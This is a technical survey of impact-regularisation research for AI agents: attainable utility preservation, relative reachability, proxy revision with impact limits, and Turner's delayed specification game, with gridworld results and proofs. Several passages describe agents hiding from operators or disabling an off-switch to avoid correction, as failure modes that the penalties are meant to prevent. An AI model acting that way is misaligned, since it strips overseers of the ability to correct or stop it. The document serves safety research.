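This example is easy because one of the auxiliary functions depends on the machine. Turner and colleagues instead used functions that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the functions contained no information about what anyone wanted. Random functions can still work because a robot that wrecks the machine can no longer reach any state with a working machine. Some of those states will probably be among the best ones under almost any random function, so its attainable value drops. A step across the floor changes the values much less because the robot can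 reverse it.

Whether this penalty protects what people want depends on the assumption that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. Turner and colleagues base this assumption on everyday experience and treat their experiments as supporting evidence. The penalty would miss a side effect that matters a great deal to people but hardly changes what the agent can do.

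### Why gains in ability count as impact

AUP also penalizes the last step of the robot's detour, which brings it closer to the charging pad, because the formula uses absolute differences. This seems odd at first, since people don't usually mind an agent becoming better able to do what they want.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that if it does nothing, its operators will switch it off to correct it. An agent that is off can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so every Qᵢ is 0 in the baseline. If the agent hides somewhere in the factory, all of those values go up. A penalty on losses alone would be 0 for hiding, and the agent would keep its chance of earning the task reward. A penalty on absolute change would be large, because staying on affects almost every goal.

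The penalty reflects this only if the calculation covers enough future steps. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary function that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and an off-switch that the agent must disable within two steps to avoid shutdown. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, the penalty is only 1, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. If it compares disabling the switch with doing nothing until shutdown, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their default γ of 0.996.

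AUP discourages improvements as well as damage. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2018 that penalising differences can deter an agent from desirable changes more than penalising losses does. If an agent were asked to repair the wrecked machine, AUP would penalise it for increasing its ability to make parts, so the reward for the repair has to be larger than the penalty.

### Reward for keeping future tasks achievable

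Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. It adds a reward for being able to complete an unknown next task:

auxiliary reward = β × D(s) × the sum over i of F(i) × γ^(Nᵢ(s))

Each future task i is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability of that task, and the paper treats all tasks as equally likely. Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the task would take from the current state s. If that number is random, the formula uses the expected value of γ^(Nᵢ(s)). D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, and β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one.

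An agent with this reward would take the sushi, because moving the dish off the belt keeps every future sushi task achievable and the formula doesn't account for the person who wanted to eat it. The paper therefore adds a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start, and replaces Nᵢ(s) with the larger of the two agents' step counts. If the person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, the reference agent can never complete a sushi task. Its step count is then infinite, so γ raised to that count is 0 and the agent earns nothing for saving the dish. If a future task involves a vase that the reference agent could reach in two steps, breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward for that task by 0.81, before weighting.

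The 2020 paper also defines interference exactly. The auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if some policy does better than the baseline policy when the task reward is 0 and the agent receives only the auxiliary reward. With the reference agent in the formula, no policy can do better in a deterministic world, where chance plays no part. The agent's reward for each future task depends on the larger of two step counts, so the reward can at best equal what the agent would get by following the baseline.

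The argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. If a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. To do this, it must compare its actions with what the person was about to do on this occasion, not with an average. A simulator can rerun the same random events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

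In deterministic worlds, the improved formula creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. It therefore likely shares that measure's failure to penalize gains, including the gain from avoiding shutdown. The 2020 experiments don't test this because they contain no off-switch.

### Setting the strength

Turner and colleagues describe λ loosely as how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. They suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that the first useful behaviour is also the most cautious.

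Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same procedure for μ and judged it unsafe. Designers could lower μ a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction could take it directly to dangerous behaviour. The robot has a safe range of λ, from about 0.34 to 4.7, because the detour has a low impact. If the detour's total penalty were 0.6 instead of 0.154, the robot would not take it at any value of λ. It would stand still at any λ above about 1.36 and drive through the machine at any λ below that. Lowering λ slowly helps only if there is a low-impact way to do the task, and the designers may not know whether there is.

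Armstrong and Levinstein thought that a powerful AI might have no low-impact way to achieve its goal, because the mere news that it had done something might change economic policy or the future of AI research. They therefore looked for ways to exempt the intended effects from the penalty R. One way is to leave the content of the AI's message out of R. The penalty still blocks other routes of influence, but it doesn't make the message safe.

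Another scheme uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other calculates the vertical. Each measures its own impact as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss and little would change. Each therefore incurs only a small penalty for supplying its coordinate, and together the two coordinates let the laser hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can tell that both are on.

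*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) still counted the choice of λ among the main challenges for these methods.

### The early gridworld experiments

Between 2018 and 2020, these research groups tested their penalties in simple gridworlds, each of which gave the agent a chance to make a particular mistake. They scored the agent with a hidden performance function that included the mistake, while the agent received only its task reward and the penalty.

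In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) and trained agents using Q-learning for 10,000 episodes. On the sushi belt, relative reachability and attainable utility led to interference only when combined with the starting-state baseline. Unreachability did not lead to interference, but this was because the belt makes it impossible to return to the start whatever the agent does, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect.

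On the vase belt, the stepwise baseline prevented offsetting with every measure. The inaction baseline mostly failed, except when the penalty counted only permanent losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so that version did not penalize the rescue, and the agent had no reason to put the vase back. In a third environment, a box blocked the way, and the short route pushed it into a corner where it got stuck. Unreachability failed there with every baseline because it gave the maximum penalty for moving the box in any direction. With the other two measures, the agent pushed the box aside.

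These results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. For each combination, the experimenters tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the true performance function, which was hidden from the agent. Designers who knew that function could give it to the agent directly, so the successes show that a good strength exists but not that anyone could find it in practice.

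Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five worlds, with λ at 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary functions by default:

- In Options, the agent can wedge a crate in a corner.
- In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing up and down.
- In Correction, it can disable its off-switch. It cannot reach the goal without doing so, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished.
- In Offset, it can rescue a vase from a belt and then put it back.
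- In Interference, it can stop a pallet on its way to a person.

A full AUP agent with a stepwise baseline and a nine-step rollout achieved the best outcome in all five. Each of the other versions changes part of that design.

| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
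| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

As predicted, the agent disables the off-switch when the penalty counts only losses, stops the pallet when the baseline is the starting state, and puts the vase back when the baseline is inaction. Without a penalty, the agent never interferes or offsets, because the penalty itself causes those mistakes.

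The table overstates AUP's advantage over relative reachability. Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability with an inaction baseline and penalized only losses. They expect that it would pass all five tests with the baseline and absolute differences used in AUP. If so, the advantage came from those two choices, not from replacing states with auxiliary goals. AUP does avoid calculating the reachability between every pair of states.

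With a starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off-switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The strength of the penalty, λ, may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned it for each test, and Turner and colleagues report that their starting-state agent also left the switch alone once λ exceeded 1.

Turner and colleagues varied λ and the number of auxiliary functions for the version without rollouts. In Options, side effects began to appear as λ became small. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent cannot achieve any auxiliary goal, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the agent receives 1 − λ for succeeding. This upper limit on λ is the same in every world, whatever the auxiliary functions are.

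Five random auxiliary functions were enough to avoid the side effects. This supports AUP's assumption that attainable values for different goals are related, since otherwise it would take an enormous number of random functions to find one that resembled the true objective. The evidence covers only tiny worlds in which one action closes off a large share of all states. According to Turner's thesis, adding more functions reduced side effects in these gridworlds without making the agent worse at its task.

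The 2020 experiments on future tasks set the strength β more realistically, at the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward. Designers can check whether the agent earns that reward without knowing the true objective. The experimenters kept the sushi belt and the box, added a room with a vase on the shortest path, and built puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck along the way.

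An agent given an extra reward for being able to return to its starting state spared the vase but still pushed the box into the corner. It also got every box in the coin puzzles stuck, because it had already lost that reward by collecting a coin, which is irreversible. The future-task agent avoided all of these side effects, but it left the sushi alone only when the formula included the reference agent.

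Those results come from an exact calculation, which ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle that puzzle but was less reliable. The agent using the network caused about one side effect per episode on the puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. It also broke the vase in about 12% of episodes, and interfered with the sushi in about 5% even with the reference agent.

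Krakovna and colleagues called avoiding these behaviours "a bare minimum" in 2018, and the experiments support little more than that. An impact penalty is meant to prevent mistakes that researchers have not anticipated, but each world tests a mistake they had already thought of.

Later work extended AUP beyond these worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied it to large, randomly generated environments with learned values and a single auxiliary function, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs. Defining low impact has proved harder. Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023) reviewed the proposals up to then and described a formal account as still elusive.

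## Revising the objective step by step, with and without an impact limit

The gridworld penalties only approximate a limit on harmful side effects. In the second half of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out what happens to true utility if an impact limit works perfectly, if a human can revise the proxy at regular intervals, or if both are true.

They keep their model and the compactness condition from Theorem 2, and also assume that the true utility U and the resource function C are smooth, with U *concave* and C *convex*. So if the world moves steadily in any one direction, the rate at which it gains utility never rises and the rate at which it uses resources never falls.

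The content recommender meets these conditions. As before, it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) for revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, where U is 16. Its best possible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), where U is 20. The proxy can mention only two attributes at a time.

### Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed

The first remedy is a strict impact limit, under which the agent may not change any unmentioned attribute at all. Write s_J for the attributes that the proxy mentions and s_K for the rest. The human gives the agent the proxy

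Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K at the start)

The proxy Ũ is the true utility U with every unmentioned attribute set to its starting value. By Proposition 2, if the agent leaves those attributes unchanged, Ũ equals U in every state it visits. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, so overoptimisation cannot occur. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper called this more a definition than a theorem, which is fair, since the result follows directly from the assumption.

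How much the agent gains depends on which attributes the human picks. If the proxy contains revenue and diversity, engagement stays at 1 and well-being at 7, which leaves 50 of the 100 resource units for revenue and diversity. The agent moves resources from diversity to revenue until both equal 5. It stops at (5, 1, 5, 7), where U is 18, because any further transfer would lower their sum.

Optimizing the original proxy, revenue plus engagement, brings no improvement under the same limit. Those two attributes have only 2 units of resource between them, already split equally, so the agent stays at 16. The limit keeps the agent from ruining diversity and well-being, but it also keeps the agent from taking any resource from them, even though a small loss there would allow a large gain elsewhere.

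Proposition 2 also requires the proxy to assign the correct values to the mentioned attributes. If the human weights revenue ten times as heavily as diversity, the agent ends near (7.04, 1, 0.70, 7), where U is 15.7, lower than at the start, even though the agent obeyed the impact limit.

A penalty of finite strength behaves differently from a strict limit. Such a penalty could subtract λ from the original proxy for each unit by which the agent lowers diversity or well-being.

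| λ | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 19.0 |
| 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 2 | (3.16, 3.16, 6.32, 6.32) | 19.0 |
| 7 or more | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |

At λ = 1 the penalised proxy equals U − 14, so the agent maximises true utility. This happens because a unit of diversity or well-being is worth exactly 1 in the example. A designer who knew the right λ for every unmentioned attribute could already write those attributes into the proxy.

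Both the strict limit and this penalty require distinguishing unmentioned attributes from mentioned ones. Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability do not make that distinction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that avoiding impact on a large and unknown set of attributes will probably remain hard.

### Letting the human revise the proxy or stop the agent

The second remedy drops the impact limit, and the human returns at intervals of length δ. Each time, the human reviews everything that has happened and sends the agent either a proxy or the signal OFF. After OFF, the state stops changing. After a new proxy, the agent chooses a path along which that proxy rises, where possible, and would eventually approach its highest possible value. If the human sends the same proxy again, the agent continues on the same path.

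This protocol allows the agent to waste resources. For example, the agent could raise revenue from 1 to 1.01 and cut diversity from 7 to 0 without using the resources this frees. That would satisfy the protocol, because the proxy increases, but U would fall from 16 to 9.01.

A human who judges each option by its worst case therefore does best to send OFF immediately, for a gain of 0 (Proposition 3). In the proof, the agent raises one mentioned attribute at a rate of ε and lowers one unmentioned attribute at a rate of 1/ε, so the exchange gets worse as ε shrinks. In a world with floors, the agent can keep this up only until the unmentioned attribute reaches its floor, but the proof requires the exchange to last only a moment.

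Revising the objective more often doesn't help, because nothing limits how fast the agent can act, so it can do the damage in any interval, however short. In one reviewer's summary of the proposition, an agent that can move arbitrarily far in one step is basically the same as an unsupervised one.

### An agent that wastes nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and rule out the wasteful agent by assumption. A state is *efficiently reachable* if the agent could not have done at least as well on the proxy while changing some attribute less and no attribute more. Cutting diversity to 0 to gain 0.01 of revenue fails this test, because a much smaller cut would have produced the same revenue.

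Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compares only the changes to unmentioned attributes, which is usually a stricter requirement. Suppose the agent takes resources from well-being to raise revenue to 3, which gives (3, 1, 7, 6.40). It could have reached the same proxy score of 4 with less harm to well-being at (2, 2, 7, 6.56). The thesis definition rejects the first state, but the published definition accepts it because the second state changes engagement more.

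Efficiency is itself a weak impact limit, so "revision alone" already includes some impact limiting. An agent that maximises the proxy minus any positive penalty on the size of each change will always end in an efficiently reachable state. Efficiency doesn't prevent overoptimisation, though. With a fixed proxy, an efficient agent still ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), because reaching that state requires using up all the diversity and well-being.

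Efficiency does provide a guarantee over short distances. In Theorem 3, the human mentions the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, each of which must be strictly more sensitive than every attribute left out. The proxy is again U with the unmentioned attributes at their current values, although the agent can now change them. Then, within some neighbourhood of the current state, every efficiently reachable state with a higher proxy score also has a higher true utility.

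The proof compares what a resource gains with what it loses. Near the current state, every mentioned attribute has a sensitivity above α + g and every unmentioned one a sensitivity below α − g, for some numbers α and g > 0. An efficient agent never raises an unmentioned attribute, since that would use resources and add nothing to the proxy. It can only take from the unmentioned attributes and give to the mentioned ones. Moving r units of resource therefore adds at least

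(α + g)r − (α − g)r = 2gr

to true utility, apart from an error caused by the sensitivities changing along the way. The error grows with the square of the distance moved, so over a short enough distance the gain is larger.

With the starting sensitivities of 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, moving one unit of resource from well-being to revenue should add 0.43 to U. It adds only 0.34, because revenue becomes less sensitive as it rises from 1 to 1.41.

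A NeurIPS reviewer described the theorem as roughly a small step of gradient descent restricted to the J largest components. Gradient descent is the standard method of improving a function by repeatedly moving a little in the direction that helps most. Hadfield-Menell suggests in his thesis that the result may partly explain why optimisation tends to work well in the short term in real life. People write objectives that fit the circumstances they can see, and the objectives go wrong once those circumstances have changed enough.

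### The speed limit, and where revision stalls

Proposition 4 uses the local guarantee to determine how often the human must revise. If the time between revisions is δ and the agent's speed stays below ε, the agent moves less than ε × δ between revisions. As long as that distance fits inside the neighbourhood from Theorem 3, true utility is higher throughout the interval than at the beginning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take this to mean that the agent must not change the world too quickly relative to the time people take to react.

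The safe distance varies widely. From (1, 1, 7, 7), an efficient agent has to move about 8.5 units, for example to (7, 1, 7, 1), before it can bring U back down to 16. From (4, 4, 7, 4.36), where well-being is nearly as sensitive as revenue and engagement, moving resources from well-being to revenue can undo the gains within about 0.5 units. If the agent moves one unit per hour, the human has more than eight hours to react in the first case and about half an hour in the second.

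The guarantee compares each state only with the start of the interval, so it allows the agent to overshoot. The agent could pass through (5, 5, 5, 5) and end its first interval at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74). U is 19.5 there, which counts as an improvement on the starting value of 16 even though U was falling for the last part of the interval.

In the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, contributor Flo found it interesting that the frequency of revision matters even if every movement is reversible. The human can move the recommender back after it overshoots, but users live with the worse state until then. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell draws the practical lesson that companies should shorten the delay between noticing an unexpected consequence and adjusting the system.

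Even with very frequent revisions, the method can fail to reach the best state. The first proxy includes revenue and engagement, and the agent may take resources for them from diversity, well-being or both. If it takes equally from both, it passes through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the human can send OFF. If it takes only from well-being, it arrives at (4.12, 4.12, 7, 4.12), where U is 19.4.

At that point revenue, engagement and well-being all have a sensitivity of 0.12, and diversity has 0.07. The human would like the agent to move resources out of diversity, but a proxy with two attributes cannot guarantee this. If the proxy includes any two of the three equal attributes, the agent may take resources from the third instead of from diversity, which would lower U. No two attributes are strictly more sensitive than the rest, so Theorem 3 no longer applies, and a cautious human sends OFF.

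This is the worst state in which the recommender can stall from this start, provided the human revises often enough. If the agent's speed and the interval between revisions are fixed, the guarantee stops holding earlier. For example, if the agent can move 2 units between revisions, this happens on the same path at (3.60, 3.60, 7, 5.01), where U is 19.2.

A larger proxy would avoid the stall. If it could include three attributes, the human would name revenue, engagement and well-being, and the agent could reduce only diversity. More generally, a proxy that can include all but one of the L attributes loses its guarantee only when all L sensitivities are equal, which happens at the optimum. If people can list only a small fraction of what they care about, progress may stall much further from the optimum.

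### Revision with an impact limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the combination *interactive impact minimization*. At each revision, the human gives the agent a proxy that contains the most and least sensitive attributes. The agent moves resources between these two and holds all other attributes fixed.

An impact limit lets the human choose where resources come from as well as where they go. When the human only revises the objective, they name the attributes that should gain resources, and all others are at risk. Under the limit, the others are safe, and the human names the least sensitive attribute to let the agent reduce it.

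If the agent starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), the human can first give it a proxy with revenue and diversity. The agent then moves to (5, 1, 5, 7), as it did under the impact limit alone. Engagement is now the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least, and a second proxy with those two takes the agent to (5, 5, 5, 5).

| Arrangement | Attributes in the proxy | Final state | True utility | Why the agent stops |
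|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proxy | Revenue, engagement | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | The other attributes are at their floors |
| Impact limit, one proxy | Revenue, diversity | (5, 1, 5, 7) | 18 | The two are balanced and the rest may not change |
| Revision alone, worst case | Revenue, engagement | (4.12, 4.12, 7, 4.12) | 19.4 | Three sensitivities tie, so the human sends OFF |
| Impact limit and revision | Revenue, diversity; then engagement, well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | All four sensitivities are equal |

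Revision alone does better here than the impact limit alone, but it depends on a human paying attention. If nobody sends the next signal, the efficient agent continues towards 14.1, whereas the agent with the impact limit stays at 18 for as long as it runs. Combining revision with the impact limit keeps this advantage, because a late revision delays the next improvement but doesn't undo the last one.

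The impact limit also ends the stall. At (4.12, 4.12, 7, 4.12), the human gives the agent a proxy that contains revenue and diversity. The limit keeps engagement and well-being fixed, so the agent can raise revenue only by lowering diversity, and U rises from 19.4 to 19.7. Two more proxies bring U to 20.

The recommender usually needs more than two rounds. In each round, the agent sets the squares of the two chosen attributes to the average of those squares. Starting from (1, 3, 5, 8.06), U rises from 17.06 to 19.49, 19.91, 19.97 and 19.99 over four rounds and keeps approaching 20. If a thousand attributes all start away from their best levels, the human needs at least 500 rounds, because a two-attribute proxy changes only two of them per round.

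The results do not show that human involvement is necessary. A reviewer objected to the submitted version's claim that interactivity was necessary, noting that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had shown only that it was sufficient. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that some interactivity is "desirable" in the scenario. The penalty with λ = 1 also reaches 20 without any revision, although only a designer who already knew the right exchange rates could have chosen it.

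### Why the combination converges

Proposition 5 states that this process converges to a state, or a set of states, with the highest possible true utility. The proof has three steps.

First, utility never falls. The agent changes only the attributes in the proxy, so by Proposition 2 every increase in the proxy is an equal increase in U. Since U never falls and the compactness condition gives it a maximum, it must converge.

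Second, the process cannot settle at a state s* where the sensitivities differ. If they differed, a proxy containing the most and least sensitive attributes would let the agent raise U above U(s*). The process also cannot settle while resources are left over, because the agent could then raise both attributes. So all sensitivities at s* equal the same number α, and C(s*) = 0.

Third, such a state is optimal. Equal sensitivities mean that ∂U/∂sᵢ = α × ∂C/∂sᵢ for every attribute i at s*. Let s′ be any other possible state. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so

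0 ≥ C(s′) − C(s*) ≥ the sum over i of (s′ᵢ − s*ᵢ) × ∂C/∂sᵢ(s*)

A concave function never lies above its tangent, so

U(s′) − U(s*) ≤ the sum over i of (s′ᵢ − s*ᵢ) × ∂U/∂sᵢ(s*)

The right-hand side of the second line is α times the sum in the first line. That sum is at most 0, so no possible state has a higher utility than s*.

The published paper puts the derivatives of U in the first line and those of C in the second. This error makes the argument invalid as written, but it does not affect the theorem. The June 2020 supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, and the thesis both have the derivatives in the correct order.

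In the recommender, s* is (5, 5, 5, 5), each derivative of C is 10, each derivative of U is 1, and α is 0.1. For s′ = (7, 7, 1, 1), the sum in the first line is 10 × (2 + 2 − 4 − 4) = −40. Multiplying by α gives −4, which equals 16 − 20.

The third step relies on the shapes of U and C. Suppose there are two nonnegative attributes, with U = s₁² + s₂² and s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10. The sensitivities are equal at (5, 5), where U is 50, but (10, 0) gives 100. This U is not concave, because it rewards putting everything into one attribute, and an agent that starts at (5, 5) may stay there.

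### Three conditions the proof leaves out

The second step of the proof assumes that the agent makes enough progress in each interval to use an available improvement before utility settles. But the protocol only requires the agent to approach the best proxy score eventually, and the human may change the proxy long before then.

Suppose the recommender starts slowly on every new proxy. In the first interval, it raises revenue from 1 to 1.5 by reducing diversity. Engagement is now the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least, so the human switches the proxy to those two, and the recommender raises engagement from 1 to 1.75. The human switches back and revenue rises from 1.5 to 1.875, then switches again and engagement rises from 1.75 to 1.9375. Each step raises one attribute above the other, which leads the human to switch again, but the steps keep getting smaller. Revenue and engagement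 both approach 2, diversity and well-being approach 6.78, and U settles at 17.6.

The agent follows every rule of the protocol, and U never falls, but the process does not converge to the optimum. It does converge if, in every interval, the agent achieves at least some fixed share, such as 10%, of the gain still available under the current proxy. The process then cannot settle at a state with unequal sensitivities, because the available gain near such a state stays above some positive amount, and repeated shares of it would eventually push U past its supposed limit.

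Research on numerical optimisation includes such a condition. *Analyzing and Improving Greedy 2-Coordinate Updates for Equality-Constrained Optimization via Steepest Descent* (Ramesh, Mishkin and colleagues, 2023) studies how to minimise a function of n variables whose sum must stay constant. At each step, its method changes the two variables with the largest and smallest partial derivatives. This choice closely matches Proposition 5 in a world where every unit of every attribute costs the same and all resources are in use.

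With a set step size, Ramesh and colleagues prove that each step reduces the remaining error by at least a fixed percentage. They assume that the derivatives don't change too abruptly and that a large error always comes with clearly unequal derivatives. The guaranteed percentage for this rule is much larger than the known one for pairs picked at random, and at least eight times as large with four variables. Random pairs still converge on average, which suggests that under a perfect impact limit a human who ranks the attributes badly loses time more than utility.

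**An optimum away from the floors.** The proof also assumes that the agent can always take resources from the least sensitive attribute, which it cannot do if that attribute is at its floor.

Suppose a regulation keeps diversity at 6 or above. The first proxy, revenue and diversity, takes the recommender to (3.74, 1, 6, 7), and the second, engagement and well-being, takes it to (3.74, 5, 6, 5), where U is 19.74. Revenue is now the most sensitive attribute and diversity the least, so the human names those two as the next proxy. The process stops there because the agent cannot lower diversity to raise revenue. The best state that the regulation allows is (4.62, 4.62, 6, 4.62), where U is 19.86.

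The human can avoid this by ignoring attributes at their floors when choosing the least sensitive one. The last step of the proof then needs a small change, because an attribute at its floor may have a sensitivity below α at the new optimum. Every other possible state has at least as much of that attribute, and any extra is worth at most α per unit of resource, so no other state does better.

Even when the human skips attributes at their floors, the steps can still be very small. If diversity is only slightly above its floor, the human has to name it, and the agent can move only a tiny amount before it gets stuck. Ramesh and colleagues find the same problem in a rule that LIBSVM, a widely used machine-learning package, followed up to version 2.7. They could not rule out that the number of such steps grows exponentially. Choosing the pair that allows the largest move guarantees real progress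 on every step. To do this, the human has to consider how far an attribute can still fall as well as how little it matters.

The model allows a proxy with just one attribute, since it requires only that the proxy mention fewer than L. Under the impact limit, however, a proxy needs at least two attributes to be useful once all resources are in use, because the agent may not take resources from attributes the proxy omits. The recommender would remain at (1, 1, 7, 7) whichever single attribute the human named. If it started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with most of its resources unused, a proxy for revenue alone would take it to (9.85, 1, 1, 1), and no later proxy with one attribute could improve on that.

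### Which assumptions the combination needs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that combining the two remedies requires the assumptions of both the impact-minimising agent and the efficient, interactive agent. Their proof requires only some of those assumptions, but it also requires a minimum amount of progress, which neither remedy requires alone.

| Assumption | Impact limit alone | Revision alone | Combination |
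|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent leaves unmentioned attributes exactly as they are | Yes | No | Yes |
| The human can replace the proxy at regular intervals | No | Yes | Yes |
| The human can rank attributes by sensitivity | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent wastes nothing | No | Yes | No |
| The agent moves slowly compared with the human | No | Yes | No |
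| The agent makes enough progress in each interval | No | No | Yes |

The agent no longer has to be efficient when revision is combined with an impact limit, because it can't waste resources it isn't allowed to change. If it wastes resources while moving them between the two attributes in the proxy, U still rises whenever the proxy does. The speed limit is also unnecessary, because the proxy and the true utility stay equal however far the agent moves. A fast agent is therefore an advantage in the combination, although it is dangerous under revision alone.

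However, the combination relies on an exact impact limit, and small violations matter more as the agent approaches the optimum. In the example that started at (1, 3, 5, 8.06), the first round adds 2.4 to U and the fifth adds only 0.004. If the agent let one of the fixed attributes drop by 0.01 in the fifth round, U would fall. With an imperfect limit, the human should therefore stop revising once the expected gain is smaller than the likely loss from violating the limit.

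The model also assumes that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, that the human knows the sensitivities, and that the agent accepts each new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the human's ability to keep revising the proxy "key", and Hadfield-Menell notes in his thesis that the protocol took for granted the power to stop the system and change its incentives.

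## Why an agent that expects a correction should keep options open

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's protocol, the agent pursues each proxy as if it were final, and the impact limit is an extra assumption. In a chapter of his thesis, Turner studies an agent that knows from the start that its objective is provisional. This gives the agent its own incentive to avoid irreversible changes, which could stop it from achieving whatever the human asks for later. Turner shows that this incentive can be written as a term in the agent's reward that looks much like an impact penalty.

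### The delayed specification game

Turner's *delayed specification game* is a kind of *assistance game*, a model in which a human and an AI agent share one objective but only the human knows what it is. Both see the full state of the world. The agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each reward function the human might have. It learns nothing more about the true function until the human reveals it at some unknown step. The human does nothing else in the game.

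One of his examples is an Uber driver who has no customer yet. The next route is an objective that the driver will learn later, so it makes sense to wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

Once the agent knows the true function, it should simply follow the best policy for it. The open question is how to act before then. Write R for the true reward function, sᵢ for the state at step i, and V_R(s) for the highest discounted total the agent can earn from state s under R. If the correction arrives at step t, the agent's total is

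R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1) R(s_(t−1)) + γ^t V_R(s_t)

The agent doesn't know R, so it averages this total over its prior. Before the correction, its behaviour cannot depend on which reward function is true, so each R(sᵢ) becomes the state's average reward, R̄(sᵢ). After the correction, it can adapt its behaviour to R, so the last term becomes V̄(s_t), the average of the best totals under each possible function.

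Theorem 3.7 of the thesis also averages over the possible correction times. By this theorem, the best policy before the correction maximises the sum of the average reward collected while waiting and the average ability to pursue the possible objectives from wherever the agent is when the correction comes.

Turner expresses the second part with a measure called POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of (V_R(s) − R(s))

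Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the remaining total into an average per step. A state has high POWER if the agent could do well from there under many of the objectives in its prior. The switched-off state has a POWER of 0 if it earns 0 under every objective and the agent can never be switched on again.

How much weight the agent should give to average reward and to POWER depends on the prior and on how long the correction is likely to take. If the correction is likely to come extremely late, the agent's best strategy is to maximise average reward. If the prior treats all states alike, every state has the same average reward, so the agent should maximise only POWER until the human corrects it.

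### A fixed chance of correction at each step

Suppose the human has the same chance p of revealing the objective at each step, so the average wait is 1/p steps. Turner recommends this distribution of waiting times when designers know only the average wait, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average. It is also *memoryless*, meaning that the time already spent waiting gives no information about the time left, so the agent never has to count steps.

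The probability that no correction has come by step i is (1 − p)^i, and the probability that it comes exactly at step i is p(1 − p)^(i−1). Each state sᵢ after the first therefore contributes

(1 − p)^i γ^i R̄(sᵢ) + p(1 − p)^(i−1) γ^i V̄(sᵢ)

to the expected total. Taking out the common factor gives

[(1 − p)γ]^i × [R̄(sᵢ) + p/(1 − p) × V̄(sᵢ)]

The second bracket depends only on the state, so it is an ordinary reward function. The first bracket is an ordinary discount, with (1 − p)γ in place of γ. Theorem 3.9 is an equivalent form of this result, with everything multiplied by 1 − p. The result makes the problem far easier to solve, because planning with hidden information is extremely hard in general, while efficient methods exist for ordinary reward functions.

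The weight p/(1 − p) is the odds of a correction at any step. It is about 0.11 at p = 0.1 and 1 at p = 0.5.

### A shortcut that cannot be undone

Suppose the factory robot now carries boxes all day, with γ = 0.9. If it drives straight through the hall, it delivers one box per step, but the first trip wrecks the machine for good. If it takes the detour, it delivers 0.8 boxes per step on average. The designers will eventually tell it whether they want boxes (90% probability) or machine parts (10%). Each item of the right kind earns a reward of 1, and a working machine makes one part per step.

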